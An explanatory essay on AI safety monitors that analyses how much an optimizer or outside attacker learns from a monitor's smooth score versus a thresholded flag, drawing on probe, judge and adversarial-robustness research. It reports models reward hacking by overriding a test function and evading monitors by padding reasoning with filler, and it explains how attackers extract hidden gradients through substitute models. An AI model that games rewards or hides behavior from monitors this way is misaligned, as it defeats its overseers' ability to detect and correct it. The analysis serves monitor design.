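# Smooth and Thresholded Monitors: What an Optimizer Learns from an Overseer's Output

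## What a monitor reports and who optimizes against it

In AI safety, a monitor is any system that examines a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for unwanted behavior, such as helping with a cyberattack or cheating on a test. AI companies run monitors on conversations with the public, and researchers also use them during training to discourage such behavior. Most monitors first compute a numerical score, which is higher the more suspicious the material looks. A monitor can report that score, or it can report only a flag showing whether the score passed a threshold. A training algorithm, an attacker or a developer may act as an optimizer, searching for outputs or models that the monitor rates favorably. What the optimizer finds depends a good deal on whether the monitor reports the score or only the flag.

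### Probes, judges and reward models

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the company Reflection AI that has about 350,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and monitors a model with 501 billion. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for cyber misuse after every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes against the same kind of misuse in public versions of its Gemini model.

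A judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, asked a large Qwen3 model for a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a genuine attempt at the task and 10 meant a response that only manipulated the evaluation. Some judges, such as the one Kramár and colleagues tested, return a yes or no directly, so there is no need to choose a threshold afterwards.

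A reward model is a network trained to give each response a numerical reward, usually from pairs of responses to the same prompt labeled with which one people preferred. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard assumption that the probability of preferring response a to response b is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when a's reward is 2 points higher. A reward model works as a monitor when the preferences it was trained on include a dislike of the unwanted behavior, although its scale is reversed, so a high number is good.

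### From a score to a flag

A threshold τ turns a score into a flag, which is 1 if the score is above τ and 0 otherwise. The monitor of Alfano and colleagues uses a probe that scores every token, and it flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain bad behavior. A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good ones it flags. At rates of 80% and 5%, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. About six in seven of the 575 flagged transcripts are false alarms, because there are far more good transcripts than bad ones.

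Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Wong and colleagues measured a single probe at three thresholds on answers to programming problems. The last two columns below show their rates applied to the 10,000 transcripts.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 13 | 79 |
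| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 51 | 950 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 88 | 3,930 |

They had picked these thresholds to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, which contained other kinds of deception. On the programming answers, the second threshold gave nearly twice the intended rate and the third about four times. A false positive rate therefore applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. The choice of threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless text unrelated to cybersecurity, such as ordinary user traffic.

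The false positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers an AI agent that a monitor checks ten times during one task. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by whole conversations. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data.

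A score that ranks cases well can still work poorly as a flag once a threshold is applied. Researchers usually summarize a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. One of Gao's probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. That is a small sample (the study was planned with at least 40), but the same problem can arise with other scores because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

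### Training, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes outputs with high reward more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising or lowering the probability of outputs that the model has actually sampled. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others. In the notation of *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large training system, response i has the advantage

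A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so. If four responses earn 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others of about −0.58.

Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If all responses earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Likewise, if a monitor deducts a fixed penalty from the reward of each flagged response, flagging every response in the group, or none, leaves the advantages unchanged.

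Many training runs add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

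Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. Wong and colleagues created an example by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems, with 3 points for passing all tests and half a point for code that compiles. The prompt included the name of the function the evaluator would call, run_tests(). A model that writes its own run_tests() replaces the real tests and can get the full 3.5 points without solving the problem. In every training run without a monitor on the standard set of problems, the model ended up doing this.

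Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward stands in for the true reward that the designers care about, and it is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the model may adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues also show that a proxy usually remains hackable when it is made coarser, so that it overlooks fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes. Replacing a score with a flag therefore does not, by itself, make a monitor safe to optimize against.

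The informal version is Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 2026). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward typically accompanies real quality early in training, but the search later reaches unusual outputs for which high reward no longer indicates quality. In the literature that *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews, this gap widens as optimization pressure increases, and it is a property of the proxy that doesn't require any intent from the optimizer.

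A monitor's score is a proxy for unwanted behavior, and a model evades the monitor when it changes in a way that lowers the score while the behavior remains. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. This cheat needs no reasoning, so two of their monitors cut the model's reasoning short, had it answer from there, and treated early commitment to the final answer as suspicious. In all six training runs against these monitors, the median score ended at zero, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%. In the runs where cheating remained common, the model had learned to open with generic planning and filler, which pushed the cheat past the point where the monitor cut.

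### Four meanings of "smooth"

People who contrast a smooth monitor with a thresholded one may have any of four properties in mind.

- Graded: the output can take many values.
- Continuous: a small change in the input moves the output only a little.
- Differentiable: the output has a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in the input or the weights would change it.
- Exposed: the optimizer can see the output or compute its gradient.

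The first three describe the function that the monitor computes. When inputs can vary by any amount, as activations can, a differentiable function is always continuous, and a continuous function that is not constant is always graded, since it cannot get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values between. Neither implication holds in reverse. Exposure depends instead on who is optimizing, so the same monitor may be open to its owner and closed to everyone else.

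A judge's score from 0 to 10 is graded, with eleven possible values. It is not continuous in any useful sense, because rewording one comment in a program may move the score by several points. It is also not differentiable with respect to the text the judge reads, because text is made of discrete tokens and cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

A judge that grades on a scale can still give many responses the same grade. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), judges graded each response in a pair separately on a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both responses the same grade in 17% of pairs, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. With 99 grades instead of 9, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. When scores cluster on a few grades, there are also fewer useful places to set a threshold. Wong and colleagues wanted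 a 5% false positive rate from each judge, but no available cutoff gave that rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The strictest cutoff they could use flagged 11.1% of the innocent programs.

A language model used as a judge assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to each grade. It can report the probability-weighted mean of the grades instead of the most likely grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that different assessments can have the same most likely grade but different means. For example, suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 2, and gives another a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 9. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the means are 5.0 and 7.8. Anyone who has the judge's weights can also differentiate the mean with respect to the numbers that represent each token inside the judge. Whether a judge is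 differentiable therefore depends on which output one uses and what one counts as the input.

A thresholded probe outputs a flag that is constant on either side of the threshold, so the flag's gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. An optimizer with access only to the flag therefore has no gradient to follow. But someone who has the probe's weights can compute the underlying score and follow its gradient down until the score falls below the threshold.

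Some outputs are sloped on one side and flat on the other. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on models trained with a per-token penalty of max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's raw score and anything above zero counts as bad. The penalty is 3 at z = 2, 0.5 at z = −0.5, and 0 at z = −1 or below. It is graded, continuous, and differentiable except at z = −1, but it also works like a threshold because lowering a token's score below −1 doesn't reduce the penalty further.

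If a company keeps a probe's scores private, outside attackers cannot follow the scores' gradient, even if it exists and is smooth. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had attacked the model without feedback from the probe. With every flagged attack counted as blocked, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is a strong result for a monitor whose output is hidden, but it does not carry over to attackers who can see how the probe responds and adjust.

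Exposure is also easy to misjudge during training. The model that Zhou and Tao trained never received the monitor's score as an input and was never told that a monitor existed. But the training algorithm used the score to change the model's weights. The monitor was therefore exposed for the purpose of evasion, because the optimizer here is the algorithm rather than the model.

### Five channels from monitor to optimizer

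A monitor's output reaches an optimizer by one of five routes. The most direct is the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Developers add the score from a probe on the model's activations to the loss, and the gradient passes back through the probe to the model's weights. This requires a differentiable score and access to the probe. The gradient tells the training algorithm which direction to move the activations for each token. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this route. When the probes stayed fixed during training, the models' activations soon moved across the probes' decision boundaries, but the unwanted behavior remained.

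Developers can instead subtract a penalty from the reward. The algorithm then gets a single number for each sampled response, with no gradient through the monitor. The penalty may grow with the monitor's score (a proportional penalty) or be a fixed amount for each flagged response (a threshold penalty). A similar method uses the monitor to label which of two responses is better and trains on those labels, which give only the ranking. Developers can also use the monitor in both the loss and the reward, as Zhou and Tao did with a probe.

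A third route is to use the monitor as a sample filter, also called screening. Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from the comparison within each group, so those responses pushed the model neither toward the flagged behavior nor away from it. Cheats that the monitor catches therefore earn no reward but are not penalized, while cheats that it misses still earn full reward.

The two remaining channels lie outside the training run. A developer can keep the monitor out of training and use it as a pass/fail test on the finished model. A developer who trains several models and keeps one that passes is optimizing against the monitor. A company can also run the monitor on live traffic, where outside users learn about it from what happens to their requests. A user who gets blocked can rephrase and try again. If the system stops an answer partway, at the token that raised the flag, the user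 also learns roughly which passage triggered the monitor.

| Channel | Optimizer | What a score reveals | What a flag reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Training algorithm | Which way to move the activations at each token | Nothing usable, since the gradient is zero |
| Reward | Training algorithm | How suspicious each sampled response looked | Which sampled responses crossed the line |
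| Sample filter | Training algorithm | Nothing more than a flag, since a filter keeps or drops | Which sampled responses survived |
| Pass/fail test | Developer | How far each finished model is from passing, if the developer sees the score | One verdict for each model |
| Response to an outside user | Attacker | How close each attempt came, if the company shows the score | Whether each attempt got through |

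Information theory gives rough sizes for some of these entries. A flag carries at most one bit per transcript. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, the monitor flags 575, and because its output is usually the same, it carries only about 0.32 bits on average. A grade from 0 to 10 can carry up to about 3.5 bits. A gradient has a separate component for every activation that the probe reads.

The optimizer can use this information to improve the model's behavior or to disguise bad behavior. If one response scores slightly lower than another, the score doesn't show whether the behavior is slightly better or just slightly better disguised. When Wong and colleagues varied how much signal their monitors gave during training, stronger signals suppressed reward hacking more, but the models also learned to evade those monitors more often. Giving the optimizer less information may not solve the problem,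 because a monitor that reveals very little also corrects very little. The challenge is to find an output that reveals enough to correct a model's behavior without also revealing how to evade the monitor.

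## How much a gradient helps an optimizer

Optimization theorists measure the value of feedback by counting the queries an algorithm needs to find the minimum of an unknown function. Each query returns the function's gradient, its value or a single bit. For a monitor, the function is the score, and its d variables are whatever the optimizer can adjust, such as the activations a probe reads or the weights of the monitored model. The examples below use d = 1,000,000, which is small for a language model.

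### The cost of a million slopes

A gradient consists of d slopes, one for each variable. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute them, works backwards from the output and applies the chain rule at every step of the calculation. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the slopes of a single output this way takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much. This multiple does not grow with d, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. However, backpropagation needs extra memory and access to the function's internal steps.

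An optimizer that receives only function values can estimate slopes with finite differences. It evaluates the function once, then changes one variable at a time and records how much the value changes. With d variables, this takes d + 1 evaluations, so estimating a million slopes takes 1,000,001 evaluations instead of about three.

It is cheaper to change all the variables at once, in a random direction Z, and measure the slope along that direction. This gives the estimate

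g = Z · (f(x + uZ) − f(x)) / u,

where x is the current point and u is a small step. Averaged over many random directions, g comes very close to the true gradient. A single g is mostly noise, because in a million dimensions the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how this noise affects the number of samples an optimizer needs. They assume that the function is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum is therefore also a global one. They also assume a limit on how steep the function can be. Each query evaluates the function on a random sample, as when a training algorithm computes its loss on a random batch of data. The table shows how many samples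 an algorithm needs under these assumptions to come within ε of the minimum, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each random sample | Samples needed | With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Values at two points | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Value at one point | d²/ε² | 100 trillion |

A second value helps so much because both values come from the same random sample, so much of the noise cancels when the algorithm subtracts one from the other. The factor of d between the first two rows results from how little computation backpropagation takes. Duchi and colleagues point out that optimizing with gradients would take as much computation as optimizing with values if each slope in a gradient took as much as one function value.

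*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the factor remains, up to logarithms, even when every value is exact and the algorithm may make random choices, so noise does not explain it either. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that, at high accuracy, deterministic algorithms need at least about d²/log d values for a problem with d variables, where about d gradients are enough. For a million variables, that is at least roughly 70 billion values against a million gradients, ignoring constants.

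### What a single bit is worth

A single bit can show which of two points has the lower value. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared this kind of feedback with noisy values. They assumed that the function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Their algorithm adjusts one variable at a time, using comparisons to find the setting that gives the lowest value. When the comparisons come from values with Gaussian noise, its error after T queries shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. No algorithm that uses the noisy values themselves can improve on that rate, whereas noisy gradients allow 1/T.

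The dependence on d is less settled in their results. They guarantee an error of about √(d³/T) for comparisons, but their lower bound for noisy values is only about √(d/T). To reach the same error, the first formula requires d² times as many queries as the second, which is a trillion times as many for a million variables.

In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) closed this gap for noiseless feedback on smooth convex functions. Over a wide range of accuracies, comparisons do as well as exact values up to logarithmic factors. Comparisons can determine the direction of a gradient but not its size, because multiplying the function by ten changes no comparison. Their algorithm therefore uses only gradient directions and decides how far to move by comparing points along each line.

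If comparisons are sometimes wrong, the optimizer can repeat each one and take the majority answer. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) notes that the number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of the comparison's advantage over guessing. A comparison that is right 60% of the time needs on the order of 100 repetitions, and one that is right 51% of the time needs on the order of 10,000.

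These results suggest that a judge that only ranks pairs of responses gives an optimizer nearly as much information as one that reports scores. They do not apply to a judge that only flags responses above a threshold, because all of those responses get the same flag, however different their scores are.

The closest theory for flags concerns membership queries, which test whether a point lies inside an unknown convex region. Here the region is the set of outputs that the monitor passes, and the optimizer searches it for the output with the highest reward. (For a linear probe with a threshold, the set of activations that pass is convex.) Given one point that passes and one that fails, the optimizer can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary and repeat, which locates the boundary to one part in a million after 20 queries. Doing this in several nearby places shows how the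 boundary is tilted. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) shows that, with d variables, about d queries are enough to find a plane that separates a failing point from the region, and about d² are enough to maximize a linear reward, both up to logarithmic factors. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026) proves that the d² figure is close to the best possible, since even randomized algorithms need about d²/log² d queries, or about 5 billion for a million variables.

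Gradient methods use a similar amount of information in total. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) observes that a method running for d steps and reading d slopes at each step also takes in about d² bits. The gradient's advantage is that it provides d numbers at once, using only as much computation as a few evaluations.

The membership algorithms also have the large advantage of starting from a point known to lie inside the region. An optimizer whose every attempt gets flagged has no such point, so it can't use bisection to find the boundary.

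### Why language models do not fit the theory

A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Swapping two internal units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so both sets of weights are equally good. If the loss were convex, the average of the two sets would be at least as good. But averaging makes the two units identical, and the network generally loses whatever they did differently. Applying convexity to text is a separate problem, because there is usually no response halfway between two others.

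Without convexity, theorists usually aim only for a stationary point, where the slope is close to zero and small changes no longer help much. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that even this weaker goal can require on the order of d/ε² exact values or d/ε⁴ noisy ones, where ε is now the slope the optimizer will tolerate. Gradient methods need about 1/ε² queries without noise and 1/ε⁴ with it. This goal is meaningless for a flag, because every point away from the threshold has zero slope and already counts as stationary.

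These lower bounds describe the hardest function in a class, and training a language model can be much easier. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, trained large models with two evaluations per step and no backpropagation. Their results were comparable to those of backpropagation on multiple tasks, and training used up to 12 times less memory. The method could also train directly for accuracy, which has no useful gradient because each answer is either right or wrong. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained all the weights of models with billions of parameters, also without backpropagation.

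A common explanation is that only a small part of the space matters. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, use a number E, which is roughly the number of directions in which the function curves strongly upward. If gradient descent needs about T steps, random search needs about E × T values instead of d × T, where d is the number of variables. With T = 100, E = 1,000 and a million variables, that means 100 gradients or 100,000 values, ignoring constants. A deterministic search would need about 100 million values, because in this case it cannot take advantage of the small E. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion through a different analysis, in which the error from using random directions depends on how many directions the algorithm tries and on the size of the model's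 output, rather than on the number of parameters.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much less efficient an optimizer will be without gradients. These studies concern ordinary fine-tuning, and it is unclear how many directions matter when a model learns to evade a monitor. A monitor can be an easy target because its output depends on few directions. A linear probe's score, for example, depends on only one direction in activation space.

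### How randomness gives a threshold a slope

Randomness also makes flags more informative. Randomized smoothing averages a function over random changes to its input, which smooths out corners and jumps. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) uses it to make functions with corners easier to minimize. The method also works on yes/no labels, and *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls this hard smoothing. An input close to the threshold is flagged under some random changes and not others, so the share of flags rises gradually as the input crosses the threshold.

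An optimizer can estimate the slope of the smoothed function from outputs alone. *Gradient-Free Methods for Non-Smooth Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2023) gives a formula for this that multiplies each random change by the value it produced and averages the results. For Gaussian noise of size σ, the corresponding formula is

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σZ) · Z] / σ,

where E stands for the average over the noise Z. This version holds even when f is a flag.

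Smoothing can also help a defender. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used Gaussian noise to build image classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. The noise gives the classifier a slope but also limits how steep it can be. For a flag, the slope is at most 0.399/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

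Reinforcement learning needs no added noise, because a language model already samples its responses at random. The score therefore varies from one response to the next, and policy-gradient methods learn from this variation. An operator who redraws the threshold at random for each response has a similar effect on the average flag.

A simple case shows how much of the slope survives. Suppose the score is linear, s = w · x, and x varies around a mean μ with Gaussian noise of size σ in every direction. The optimizer controls μ. The score then has a mean of w · μ and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Let m be the distance from the threshold τ to the mean score, measured in standard deviations:

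m = (w · μ − τ) / (σ‖w‖).

The probability of a flag and its gradient with respect to μ are

P(flag) = Φ(m) and ∇P(flag) = φ(m) · w / (σ‖w‖).

Here φ(m) = e^(−m²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at m, and Φ(m) is the area under the curve to the left of m. The gradient of the mean score is w, so both gradients point in the same direction. The threshold affects only the length, through the factor φ(m).

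The table shows the effect of raising the mean score above the threshold until nearly every sample gets flagged. The last column compares how many samples an optimizer needs with flags and with scores to estimate the gradient to a given relative accuracy. When there are many variables, flags require Φ(m)(1 − Φ(m))/φ(m)² times as many samples as scores.

| Distance m | Slope factor φ(m) | Samples per unflagged response | Samples needed with flags, relative to scores |
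|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 44 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 741 | 69 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 32,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 3.5 million | 130,000 |

Thresholding a monitor's output makes the gradient hardly any harder to estimate near the threshold, but enormously harder far from it. The figures are the same on the side where flags are rare as on the side where unflagged responses are rare.

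A small slope matters less to an optimizer than how rarely the verdict changes. A probe whose score runs smoothly from 0 to 1 can also have a tiny slope. For example, if it applies the function σ(x) from the reward-model formula to a raw score of 10, the slope is about 0.000045. But backpropagation computes that slope almost exactly, so the optimizer can multiply it by a large number. Multiplying doesn't help an optimizer that has drawn a million flagged samples and no unflagged ones.

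The figures for large distances depend heavily on the assumption of Gaussian noise. Under a logistic distribution, which produces extreme values more often, a score crosses a line 5 standard deviations away about once in 8,700 samples instead of once in 3.5 million. An optimizer may also be able to increase the noise. If it doubles σ, a distance of 5 standard deviations becomes 2.5, and one sample in 161 crosses. More randomness tends to make a language model's text worse, which limits how much the optimizer can increase the noise.

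### Whether large-scale training can pay the price

An AI company could meet some of these sample requirements, since a large training run can draw millions of samples, but unflagged responses quickly become rarer as the model's starting point moves further beyond the threshold. A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, would produce 16 million responses. In the Gaussian example, a model that starts 3 standard deviations beyond the threshold would produce about 21,600 unflagged responses in that run even if it never improved. At 5 standard deviations, it would produce about five. At 6 standard deviations, the chance of seeing even one would be less than 2%.

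More computing power extends this range only slowly. On average, the run of 16 million responses would produce one unflagged response at about 5.3 standard deviations, and a run a thousand times larger would produce one at about 6.4.

The training algorithm must also make good use of the rare responses it finds. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient if its rewards barely vary. With a fixed penalty of 1 for each flag, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 at the line, 0.037 at a distance of 3 from it and 0.0005 at a distance of 5. Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the size of updates, does not solve this because it rescales the batch as a whole, so prompts with more varied rewards still dominate.

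GRPO partly does, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. If one response in a group of 16 avoids being flagged and the rewards are otherwise equal, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. The algorithm then reinforces that response strongly, however unlikely it was. But only about one group in 47 contains such a response at a distance of 3, and about one in 218,000 at a distance of 5.

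The number of samples needed to find an unflagged response also falls as training proceeds. Each unflagged response that the algorithm reinforces makes similar ones more likely, and moving from 3 standard deviations to 2 cuts the number from 741 to 44. A model that starts at a moderate distance therefore needs the most samples only at the beginning.

Prompts also differ in how easily a response can escape the flag, and the easiest ones matter most. If the model is 5 standard deviations beyond the line on 99% of prompts but only 1 beyond it on the rest, about one response in 630 escapes the flag overall. What the model learns from the easy prompts may carry over to the others.

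The objection is therefore right about any model whose responses sometimes come near the threshold, since a threshold only delays learning for such a model. It is wrong when practically every response to every prompt lies far beyond the threshold. But in that case training on the flag cannot produce good behavior either, because the training algorithm never samples a response that the monitor would pass.

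## Hidden gradients and outside attackers

In training, the company that runs the monitor also runs the optimizer. An outside attacker faces a similar search problem, but the company can decide how much of the monitor's output the attacker sees and how many attempts to allow.

### Three levels of access

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker may only be able to send queries and read the replies. A reply can be a confidence score or just a label, so there are three levels of access.

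An attacker with the monitor's weights can compute the score and its gradient for any input. If the monitor is a probe, the attacker also needs the weights of the model whose activations the probe reads. If a company publishes its monitor or the monitor is stolen, an attacker can also search on private hardware, where the company cannot count or stop the attempts.

An attacker who sees only scores has to send every attempt to the company, which can keep a record. But the attacker can tell from the scores whether each change to a request helped, even when the monitor flags both versions.

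If the company shows only verdicts, an attacker who starts far from the threshold learns almost nothing, but one who starts close to it learns nearly as much as they would from scores.

Attackers can also use the monitor's replies to train a copy of it, known as a substitute model. Because they have the substitute's weights, they can follow its gradient instead of the one the company is hiding.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

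Researchers learned how well this works from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it, although people still recognize what it shows. Most methods for making such images follow the classifier's gradient, so some defenders built classifiers without useful gradients, an approach called gradient masking.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google that used only the labels, although Amazon's service also returned probabilities. The researchers had each service label 100 handwritten digits and trained a substitute on the answers. They then altered the images in the directions the substitute was most sensitive to, asked for more labels and retrained. After 800 queries, they used the substitute's gradient to make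 adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of them and Google's 89%. A substitute doesn't have to be a close copy, since its gradient only needs to point in roughly the right direction. In a local test, a basic substitute agreed with its target on only 78% of images.

The same method exposed gradient masking in classifiers that had seemed secure. Papernot and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. They varied how much each pixel could change, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white.

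| Largest change in training | Largest change in attack | Attack success with the classifier's own gradient | Attack success with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, attackers did better without the classifier's gradient than with it. Training on small changes had made the gradient misleading but left many of the classifier's errors in place. Training on larger changes stopped both attacks at the size used in training, but not at larger sizes. The attacks took only one step along the gradient, so a more thorough search might have found more errors.

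*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Their designers had claimed, without proof, that the defenses would withstand attackers who had the model's weights. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

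One of the seven, thermometer encoding, closely resembles a thresholded monitor. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with ones and zeros that show which thresholds the brightness exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. These thresholds have no useful gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as designed but calculated the gradient as if each threshold were a gradual ramp. The designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, and this method reduced it to 0%.

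The thresholds had also led the designers to overestimate their classifier's robustness. They measured 80% accuracy when they combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoded classifier had been trained on attacks that its own thresholds weakened, so the training did not prepare it for a stronger one. A developer who hides a monitor's gradient from the team testing it risks the same mistake.

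Adding randomness was no more reliable as a defense. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had called an attack that covered many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The two defenses that did not rely on hidden gradients both used adversarial training, and the claims made about them held up. But the better one labeled only 47% of the attacked images correctly.

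According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of hidden gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues listed this and four other warning signs, and researchers began to treat a defense as sound if it showed none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake because the signs do not cover every case.

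### Hard to search or correct

A monitor can resist attack because its errors are hard to find or because it makes few errors. The image classifiers suggest an argument that only the second kind of resistance lasts:

1. A monitor's errors include all the harmful requests and responses that it passes.
2. Hiding the score or the gradient doesn't change which ones it passes.
3. A good enough search will find some of these errors.
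4. Search methods improve, and the defender cannot prevent this.
5. Hiding therefore protects a monitor only until someone finds a better search, whereas an error that the defender has removed is safe from any search.

The first two premises are hard to dispute as long as the monitor stays the same. The third depends on how much work a good enough search takes. Athalye and colleagues don't accept extra attack time as a defense, saying that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable when the attacker has the weights and needs only computation, but less convincing when every attempt goes through an account that the company can watch and close.

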